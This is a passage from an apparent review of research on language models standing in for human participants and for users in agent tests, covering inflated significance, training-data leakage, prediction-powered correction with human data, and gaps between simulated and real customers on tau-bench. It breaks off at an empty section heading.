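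These two percentages describe different sets of effects, so they don't conflict. A program that always reported a significant effect in the expected direction would reproduce every real effect, but it would also turn every null effect into a positive one. If 100 new hypotheses hold in people and another 100 don't, a simulation with GPT-4's rates would support 76 of the first group and 72 of the second. Only 51% of the supported hypotheses would hold in people, compared with 50% of all 200. The real value is probably somewhat higher than 51%, because the 72% includes significant effects in the direction that a researcher would not have predicted.

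#### Why null effects become significant

Models' answers tend to vary less than people's, as Wang and colleagues found in economic games, and this alone can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose that changing one detail of a scenario shifts the average rating on a seven-point scale by 0.1, both in people and in a model, with 100 participants per version. The shift could be statistically significant for the model but not for people.

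| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average rating | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Difference divided by its standard error | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Standardised effect size | 0.07 | 0.33 |

A ratio above about 1.96 counts as significant, so the effect is significant in the model's answers but not in the people's, although the average changed by the same amount in both. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is also five times as large for the model. Cui and colleagues found that simulated standardised effects averaged 1.43 times the originals. Too little variation in the simulated answers could explain part of this, but it can't explain an exaggerated difference in raw percentage points.

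Adding simulated participants has a similar result. If a model varied as much as people do, using 10,000 participants per version instead of 100 would raise the ratio from 0.47 to 4.7. In human research, large samples are expensive, so significance is some evidence that an effect isn't tiny. Simulated participants cost almost nothing, and with enough of them, any change of wording that affects the model at all will become significant. Drift in the persona can also create a difference where the treatment has no effect.

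Some of the human null results may be wrong, because an experiment with too few participants can miss a small but real effect. Cui and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that the simulation amplifies such effects. Their data can't distinguish these real effects from false positives in the simulation. That would require repeating the human experiments with much larger samples.

### What a correlation across studies leaves open

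A high correlation means that larger predicted effects tend to go with larger real ones, but the predictions can still all be too large, or even have the wrong signs. If four messages change support by −1, 0, 1 and 2 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. The model ranks the messages correctly, but it predicts that all four increase support, when one reduces it and another has no effect.

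Rescaling the predictions, for instance by halving them, can remove the average exaggeration but not the errors in individual cases. If the real effects in a collection have a standard deviation σ and correlate with the predictions at r, the typical error that remains after the best linear rescaling is

σ √(1 − r²).

With r = 0.85, the typical error is 0.53σ. Suppose σ is 5 percentage points and the rescaled prediction for a new message is 2 points. The typical error is then about 2.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 7 points. Despite the high correlation across the collection, we can't tell from the simulation whether this message helps or harms.

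This calculation also assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones. The figure of 0.85 comes from text-based surveys of the US population. For Cui and colleagues' experiments in psychology and management, Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5, which leaves a typical error of 0.87σ, or 4.3 points in the same example. A researcher with a new study doesn't know which collection it resembles more.

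Hullman and colleagues conclude that agreement between simulated and human results in past studies, even under optimistic conditions, can't guarantee that a new simulation is free of systematic bias. They accept simulations for exploratory work, where a later human experiment can catch the mistakes. For confirmatory research, they accept simulations as a substitute for people only if the researcher corrects the estimates with human data.

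### Tests on well-supported effects

A simulation that disagrees with a single published experiment may be right, because the experiment may have been a fluke. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores models only on hypotheses that later, independent human studies also supported. The 45 hypotheses come from 12 studies, most of them classics. One is that people prefer a safe option when a choice concerns gains and a risky one when the same choice concerns losses. Another is that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

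The team tested ten models, each with four kinds of prompt: no description, an instruction to act as a participant, a demographic description and a backstory. One score measures whether the simulation and the human study lead to the same conclusion. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, it is

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a),

where π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data and π_a is the probability given the simulated data. If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the simulated data make it 90% likely, the score is 0.89. If the simulated data make it only 10% likely, the score is 0.11. For effects with a direction, the calculation has three possibilities: positive, negative and none.

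Overall scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Uninformative simulated data would score 0.5 on a hypothesis with two possibilities and 0.33 on one with three, so even the best result is only moderately better than uninformative data. These averages combine effects that the models clearly reproduced with others that they clearly missed or reversed.

The second score compares the sizes of the simulated and real effects. It is 1 if they match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike a correlation, it also falls when the simulated effects are too large. The 40 combinations of model and prompt scored between −0.01 and 0.29. The kind of exaggeration that Ashokkumar and colleagues found would not by itself produce scores this low. If the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were spread twice as widely, the score could still reach 0.68.

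Part of the disagreement comes from the human results used for comparison. The original study found a difference of 1.58 standard deviations between ultimatum and dictator offers, while two of the three later sources Liu and colleagues list for this effect put it at about 0.40. A model that matched those two estimates would lose points for being too low. Many of the ten models are small and inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the scores don't show what the strongest models can do.

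Adding a backstory raised overall agreement on conclusions for seven models and lowered it for three, with an average gain of 0.01. The changes within a single model were much larger.

| Model and prompt | Individual judgement | Strategic games | Social psychology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no description | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, backstory | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
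| GPT-5 Nano, no description | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 Nano, backstory | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT OSS 120b, no description | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT OSS 120b, backstory | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

With GPT-5 Nano, the backstory helped or made little difference in every case. With Gemini 3 Flash, it brought judgements closer to the human findings but moved behaviour in games much further away. A researcher who had checked the Gemini prompt only on judgement tasks would have chosen the backstory and then got worse results in an experiment on bargaining or trust.

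## Recalled results, hidden bias and correction with human data

A researcher who checks a prompt against one human study and then relies on it in another assumes it will be as accurate there. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out two conditions for using a model's answers in place of human ones. The first, no training leakage, is that the model's training data must not include the text or results of the studies used as the test. The second is that the model's errors must not change the estimated quantity. Ludwig and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so the conditions apply however it works inside.

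### How leakage inflates accuracy

Suppose a model predicts people's answers correctly 90% of the time in studies that were in its training data and 60% of the time in others. If 80% of a researcher's test studies were in the training data, the model scores 84%. If only 10% of the studies the researcher wants to simulate next were in it, accuracy on those will be 63%. Researchers like to test models on famous studies, which are the most likely to be in the training data. Sampling test studies at random from a defined family, as with Manning and Horton's 1,500 games, avoids the problem.

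Ludwig and colleagues found leakage in data that economists often use. They took descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, gave GPT-4o the first half of each, and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything it knew from after the bill was introduced, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

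GPT-4o also predicted from the descriptions whether each bill would pass. It was right for 91.2% of bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. Always predicting failure would have been right more often, for 92.6% and 94.0% of bills, because so few passed. GPT-4o's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it remembered the outcomes, and the word-for-word completions are much better evidence of leakage. Ludwig and colleagues also cite a study by Sarkar and Vafa, who asked Llama 2 to predict the risks companies faced, based on their calls with investors in late 2019. More than a quarter of its answers mentioned Covid-19.

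### The dispute over naming conventions

Leakage is harder to detect when a model has read about a type of behaviour than when it has read a particular text. A dispute about this began with *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). Groups of 24 copies of a model played the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions form. In each interaction, two randomly chosen players each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each player's prompt contained its last five interactions but didn't mention a group.

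Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and with each one the whole group settled on a single letter, much as groups of people had done in earlier experiments. They concluded that conventions can emerge among models without central coordination.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have been trained on research about such games and reproduced its findings. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the simulation's code made agreement trivial, because it cut a player's options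 to the matching letter after each success.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Flint Ashery and colleagues, defends that rule as a standard part of the naming game. The researchers also asked models whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The models' advice to repeat a successful choice makes sense for a pair, but it can prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs start by agreeing on different letters.

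Their original data support this point. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 player kept its letter after a first success 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. If every player always followed these two rules, a Q player and an M player would swap letters whenever they met, so the number of players using each letter would stay the same and the group would never converge. Agreement therefore has to come from exceptions to the rules and from how the models respond to longer histories.

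Those responses were biased towards M. Llama 3.1 had no clear preference between Q and M in the first two interactions, but by the third it chose M 56% of the time. After failing with M and then Q, it returned to M in 85% of cases, whereas after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q in only 45%. Nothing in the theory of the naming game favours M, so a model could not have learned this bias from published results. A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), found similar biases with pairs of words. Groups of Qwen and Phi models settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single players of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

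The convergence is much weaker evidence, since both explanations predict it. The payoffs also reward agreement, and Anagnou and Salge (2026) point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that researchers already knew such payoffs produce conventions. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery* (2026) removed the rewards, and a group of 24 GPT-4o players choosing among three labels still moved towards agreement. The rewards can't explain that movement, but GPT-4o may still have recognised the game.

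Leakage does little harm to claims about how groups of AI systems behave, because what a model has read is part of how it will behave in such groups, but it does much more harm to claims that people would behave the same way. Flint Ashery and colleagues explicitly say that they study groups of AI systems and don't use models as proxies for people. In a footnote, they accept that leakage may prevent useful tests of models in the ultimatum game. When they informally asked models about that game in early 2024, most of the models gave answers citing the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

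### Checking for leakage

Researchers have several ways to look for leakage or avoid it, and each has limits.

- They can ask the model to complete or recite the study. An exact match is strong evidence of leakage, but a failure proves little, as with the 11–20 game.
- They can ask whether the model recognises the study, as Barrie and Törnberg did. A model that recognises a game may still play it by following the prompt literally.
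- They can change names and other surface details. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this hides the structure of a well-known game.
- They can search the training data, if the developer has published it. Most searches look for matching strings of words and miss reworded copies. In the data for the open model Olmo 3, the authors of the study *soft contamination* found passages equivalent in meaning for 76% of the problems in one programming test and all of those in another. Translations can also escape detection, according to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which cites audits that found leakage of 1 to 45% in popular question-answering tests.
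- They can use human data that are newer than the model. This is safest with a model whose fixed weights anyone can download, because a company may change a commercial model without announcing it.
- They can use confidential data that were never online. Sending such data to a commercial model may expose them to the training of later versions.

These precautions often rule out the models that researchers most want to use. Hullman and colleagues note that the largest commercial models have imitated people best in several studies, but their developers typically don't disclose the training data.

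### Errors that differ between groups

A model that has never encountered a study can still make errors that change the study's conclusion. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether younger or older people would donate more of a $100 prize, and the two groups are the same size. The model's answers are $3 too high for younger people and $3 too low for older people.

| Average donation | Younger | Older | Everyone | Difference |
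|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $42 | $40 | $41 | $2 |
| Model | $45 | $37 | $41 | $8 |

The model's average error is zero, and its estimate for the whole population is right. But the errors add $6 to the difference between the groups, making it four times its true size. If the errors were reversed, the model would predict $39 and $43, and older people would appear more generous.

In general,

estimated difference = true difference + (average error in group 1 − average error in group 2).

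If the model were $10 too high for both groups, the difference between them would be correct but the population average would be wrong. A simulation can therefore meet the second condition for one quantity and fail it for another. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every question a researcher might ask only if it reproduces the human measurement everywhere. Knowing that its errors are small is not enough, because even if no answer is off by more than $3, the difference between two groups can be off by $6.

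The same arithmetic applies to experiments, where the two groups are the two conditions. In Gui and Toubia's study, the model may have simulated richer shoppers when the price was high. The errors would then differ between prices and distort the estimated price effect.

Even when most of a model's labels are correct, the errors can bias a study's results. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, considered studies in which a model labels texts, for example as hate speech, and the researcher relates the labels to facts about the writers. In an example with artificial data, 90% of the labels were correct, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The 40% figure depends on how they generated the data, so it could differ for other data with equally accurate labels.

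Suppose, for example, that 30% of the posts by each of two groups contain hate speech. In the first group, the model flags all of these posts and wrongly flags another 10% of the group's posts. In the second, it misses a third of the hate speech, or 10% of the group's posts. The model is 90% accurate for both groups, yet it flags 40% of the first group's posts and 20% of the second's. A standard confidence interval accounts for random variation in which posts are sampled, but not for this kind of error. Collecting more posts therefore makes the interval narrower without moving it towards the true value.

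Without human answers, researchers can't tell which version of a simulation is closest to the truth. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts for each model, and related the labels to later share prices. The size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and prompt.

### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

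Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with such errors. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in some respect, then treats the two as interchangeable in a related study. The evidence may be that effects have the same direction, that judges can't tell simulated answers from human ones, that an expert thinks the results look right, or that the model gives plausible reasons for its choices.

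Choosing better prompts, models and settings can improve this agreement in the first study. But checking whether the second condition holds in the next study requires human answers from that study, and a researcher who has enough of them no longer needs the simulation. Tests on unfamiliar material are also rare. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that compared models with people and found only one that compared models' predictions for new scenarios with human forecasts.

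Statistical calibration assumes that the model is biased. The researcher collects a smaller human sample in the study of interest, uses it to estimate the model's error and corrects the result. The corrected estimate is valid even if the model is poor, as long as certain assumptions about the samples hold. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one such method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Suppose a researcher wants to know a population's average answer to a question on a scale from 0 to 100. A model simulates 5,000 people from this population, and their answers average 46. The researcher also asks 200 real people from the same population and simulates each of them from their own description. In these 200 pairs, the people average 39 and their simulated counterparts average 47, so people answer 8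 points lower. The corrected average is

θ̂ = M + (Ȳ − m) = 46 + (39 − 47) = 38,

where M is the average of the large simulated sample, and Ȳ and m are the averages for the people and their simulated counterparts.

The result is one point below the average of the 200 people because the correction removes a likely sampling error. The model's answers for them were one point higher than for the population as a whole, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people with high answers.

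Suppose the standard deviation is 25 for people's answers, 20 for the differences within pairs and 10 for the simulated answers. The variance of the corrected average is then

20²/200 + 10²/5,000 = 2.00 + 0.02 = 2.02.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 1.42, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35.2 to 40.8. With the 200 people alone, the variance would be 25²/200, or 3.125. Reducing it to 2.02 without a model would take 25²/2.02, or about 309 people, so the simulation reduces the variance as much as about 109 extra participants would. The uncorrected simulation would have given a much narrower interval, 45.7 to 46.3, but centred on the wrong value.

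Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs, so an unlimited number of simulated answers would raise the equivalent sample from 309 to only about 312 people. Recruiting more people or using a more accurate model would help much more.

#### When the gain disappears

The basic correction helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than people's answers do. If they vary as much or more, adding the simulation makes the estimate less precise than using the people alone. A newer version of the method therefore scales the correction:

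θ̂ = Ȳ − λ(m − M).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The researcher uses the data to choose the λ that gives the estimate with the lowest variance. In the example, the best λ is about 1.56. It is above 1 because simulated answers vary less than people's, and a one-point difference between simulated answers corresponds to a larger difference between people's answers. With this λ, the estimate becomes 37.4.

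The gain depends on how strongly people's answers correlate with those of their simulated counterparts. The table keeps the same sample sizes and the same standard deviations for people and for simulated answers.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of differences | Equivalent number of people, basic | Equivalent number of people, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 20.0 | 309 | 337 |
| 0.35 | 23.5 | 226 | 227 |
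| 0.20 | 25.0 | 199 | 208 |
| 0 | 26.9 | 171 | 200 |

Gains in real studies have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which made the estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have. In two large surveys with 100 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14%. These gains are close to those in the 0.35 row of the table. If a participant costs $5 and a simulated answer costs one cent, the 5,200 simulated answers in that row cost $52 and save about $130.

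Better models may increase the gain, but people's answers are hard to predict, partly because people don't always give the same answer twice. The method works better for measurements on which people mostly agree. Ludwig and colleagues used it to study the topics of 5,000 bills, with human labels for only 250 of them. The corrected estimates were more precise than estimates from the 250 labels alone in every combination of topic, model and prompt they tried.

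#### What the correction assumes

The real and simulated people must come from the same population, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to match. If the 200 participants are students and the 5,000 simulated people represent all adults, the correction removes the model's error about students, which may be quite different from its error about pensioners. Egami and colleagues make this requirement explicit in their method, design-based supervised learning. The researcher gives every case a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human measurement, then gives more weight to the corrections from cases that were less likely to be selected.

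The human answers used for the correction must also be absent from the model's training data. This is a weaker requirement than no training leakage, because the training data may still include reports of similar studies. To avoid overfitting, the researcher should also choose the prompt using answers from one group of people and correct the result using answers from another.

The correction has to match the quantity being estimated. In the donation example, that quantity is a difference between age groups, so the researcher needs data from real people in both groups. An experiment likewise needs real people in both conditions. With 100 people in each age group and the standard deviations used above, the corrected difference would no longer be biased towards $8, but its margin of error would be about $5.60, compared with about $6.90 from the human data alone. Neither estimate would be precise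 enough to detect a true difference of $2.

Even when all the assumptions are met, the guarantee holds only on average over many large samples, so a single small sample can give a poor estimate of the model's error. The correction also matches the simulation only to what participants said. If people overstate how much they would donate, the corrected estimate will also be too high. A correction for one question or game may not apply to another, so each new setting still needs human data.

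### Why exploration needs less

A researcher who uses simulations only to decide what to test with people doesn't need to meet either of Ludwig and colleagues' conditions. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate". The final conclusion comes from the human study, so a biased simulation can lead the researcher to waste money testing a bad idea but can't by itself make that idea look confirmed. Simulations can also help find confusing instructions or faulty questions before any participant sees them.

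The simulation still has to do better than chance to be worth using. Statistical significance is a poor filter, since Cui and colleagues' simulations produced significant results almost as often for null effects as for real ones. Ranking ideas by simulated effect size may work better, but small effects are still hard to predict. In an earlier study by Manning and colleagues, simulations of situations such as bargaining over a mug predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

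When researchers run human studies only on ideas that did well in a simulation, they can find out that some of those ideas are bad, but they miss any good ones that the simulation led them to reject. They can estimate how often this happens by including a few randomly chosen rejects in the human study. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose their studies, along with the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust simulations for this purpose in each field.

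## Prompted models as stand-ins for users in tests of AI systems

Developers of AI assistants depend heavily on simulated people for testing. An assistant that changes orders or helps to write a letter has to ask questions and cope with half-explained requests, so a fixed list of test questions isn't enough. The test also needs someone to answer the assistant, and developers often prompt a second language model, called a user simulator, to do this.

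The main attractions of simulated users are low cost and repeatability. Dou, Galley and colleagues (*SimulatorArena*, 2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and nine assistants, and put the cost of simulation at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation. A developer can run the same simulated user after every change to the assistant, whereas a person who has done a task once is no longer new to it.

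### How the prompt and the model affect the score

A simulator's prompt usually gives the user's goal, the facts the user knows and the user's manner. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents (models that can look things up and make changes through software tools).

- **Goal:** exchange a keyboard and a thermostat for different models, or only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available.
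- **Facts:** the customer's name, ZIP code and order number.
- **Manner:** "detail-oriented", and keen to settle everything at once.

The agent doesn't see this text and has to find out what the customer wants. It succeeds if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the information the task requires.

A simulated user can make a good agent fail by omitting the second-best option, or make the agent's work easier by giving every detail unprompted. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the customer returns an air purifier. A human participant playing the customer typed fragments, such as just a name and ZIP code, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.

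The choice of simulating model also affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent for 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of about nine points would look like real progress if it were between two agents. Newer models may have seen the published tasks in training, which could explain part of the difference.

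### A writing test repeated with people

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested personalised writing systems with GPT-4o as the user, then with people. The systems summarised short Wikipedia articles, and the user edited each summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. Gröner and Chiou compared three methods:

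- The baseline ignored the user's edits.
- The example method put up to five earlier pairs of original and edited summaries into the prompt.
- The preference method kept a written list of the user's tastes and updated it after every edit.

They scored each summary by how similar it was to the edited version, on the assumption that a good summary needs little editing.

The simulation covered 20 articles and four audiences. Both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edited summary and then stopped improving, except on summaries for managers, where the baseline did about as well, apparently because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were already close to its simulation of what managers want.

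The human version used ten articles and two audiences, and 30 participants remained after exclusions. With the example method, the last summary was not significantly closer to the edited version than the first was. With the preference method, the last summary was significantly closer, but the eight people in that group had mostly deleted sentences. This method also made participants wait longer, which may have tired them or driven the more careful ones away. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method was worth its extra computation, the opposite of what the simulation had suggested.

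GPT-4o was an easier user to learn from because its edits were more thorough and more consistent than people's. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for those by people, who often cut text without rewriting any of it. GPT-4o was also both the simulated user and the system being tested, so the system only had to learn the preferences of another copy of the same model.

The human result is weak evidence against the two methods, since a test with groups of 8 to 13 people can easily fail to detect a real improvement. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, although some of them may have thought it was good enough. An unedited summary also gets a perfect score, whether the user liked it or couldn't be bothered to change it.

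### Success rates with simulated and real customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on 165 τ-bench tasks from a shop and an airline. They had 451 people in the United States and 31 models play the customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

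The simulated customers were more forthcoming and more patient than the human ones. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They used polite expressions in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, while simulators often suggested another way to proceed.

Even the human figure may be too high for ordinary customers. The participants acted from written instructions, and the researchers used GPT-5 to screen out conversations where participants hadn't followed the instructions well enough, but real customers who are confused or careless can't be screened out.

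Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

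Task success also differs from user satisfaction. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check counted as failures, perhaps because they hadn't noticed a wrong database entry or there was another acceptable solution. Simulated ratings don't substitute for people's judgements. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as more human-like than the participants did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again.

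### The people whom agents serve worst

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in four countries for 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. It succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, compared with 50.0% when GPT-4o also played the customer. The differences were larger on some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation.

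Part of this last difference is a statistical artefact. The researchers classified those tasks as hardest because the agent had failed in all five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so new simulated runs would probably have gone better too. This effect can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

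The table compares groups of participants. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between success rates with simulated and real users across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
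| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Speakers of African American Vernacular English got the worst service, and the simulation also predicted their results least well. The difference in success between them and speakers of Standard American English remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the speakers of African American Vernacular English in the study were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were White, so the cause may be something other than dialect. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

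Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began with the user, for example when the user misunderstood something or followed only part of an instruction. A developer who studies only simulated conversations will see too few failures that begin with the user.

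### Building better simulated users

One approach is to describe each user in more detail. Dou and colleagues extracted profiles from real conversations, covering what users knew, what they wanted and how they wrote. The profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of AI assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Each correlation covers 27 combinations of an assistant with a difficulty level (for tutoring) or a document type (for writing), so some of the agreement may reflect how hard the tasks were rather than how good the assistants were. The method also requires a real conversation for every simulated user.

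Another approach is to train a model on what users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Training worked better when they started from a base model, which fits Kang's argument for using base models as simulators. When UserLM-8b replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, the assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

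Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but a simulator can also lower the score by explaining the task badly. In the τ-bench comparison, UserLM-8b and three other specialised models produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to these models' difficulty following complex instructions. UserLM-8b's likeness score was 62.0, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model.

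Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained the user simulator UserLM-2.0 by rewarding it both for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a model trained against a fixed detector soon learned a narrow range of message lengths that fooled it.

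A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors and evaded at least one of three detectors.

| User | Share of the task conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| SFTUser-14B, best earlier release | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
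| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is a large improvement, but mostly in staying on task. The strictest detectors, each trained on a single simulator, gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being human, down from 25.3% before the reward training. On tasks with seven separate requirements, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid.

Gul and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge of naturalness, but it did much worse than the retrained detector. By contrast, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a language model judge whether a reply could have come from a particular user, given that user's history. They found that training simulators with this judge beat earlier training methods in both automatic and human evaluations. The user's history may give the judge something more definite to compare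 the reply with.

The most direct evidence that realism matters comes from using simulators to train assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The copy trained with a role-playing model beat the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages beat the original 58% of the time.

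### Comparisons a simulation can support

Developers often need only to rank several agents, not to know their exact success rates. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions and compared the resulting rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The SimulatorArena simulator came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it put six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator with the highest overall score, which also covers likeness to real users, had a correlation of 0.44, or ten pairs in the wrong order.

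Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Four existing sets of quality checks each caught at most six, and none caught the favouritism. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

Simulated users suit regression testing, in which a developer repeats the same tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. The simulating model, its prompt and its settings must stay fixed, and each task needs several runs. Simulated users are also good for finding faults. If an agent cancels the wrong order after a clear request, the developer can confirm the mistake from the record, even though the user was simulated. A test without failures is much less informative, because the simulated users may never have behaved in the ways that expose a fault.

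A higher simulated score doesn't guarantee that a new version is better for people, as this invented example shows.

| Success rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give full details | 80% | 85% |
| Users who give few details | 60% | 40% |
| Simulation, in which everyone gives full details | 80% | 85% |
| Real users, half of each kind | 70% | 62.5% |

Claims about how often real users succeed or how satisfied they are therefore need trials with real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. To estimate a success rate of about 64% to within five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 360 conversations with different people, and more if it wants to report results for separate groups. Statistical calibration could reduce that number, but only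 if the simulated users tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people.

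## Inferring human motives from the prompts that work

A developer who tests an assistant on simulated users mainly wants to know what users will do. Some researchers also hope to learn why people behave as they do. If a prompt about generosity makes a model give away 70% of its money, perhaps the people who give away 70% are generous. Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a systematic method in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations*.

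### Searching for behavioural codes

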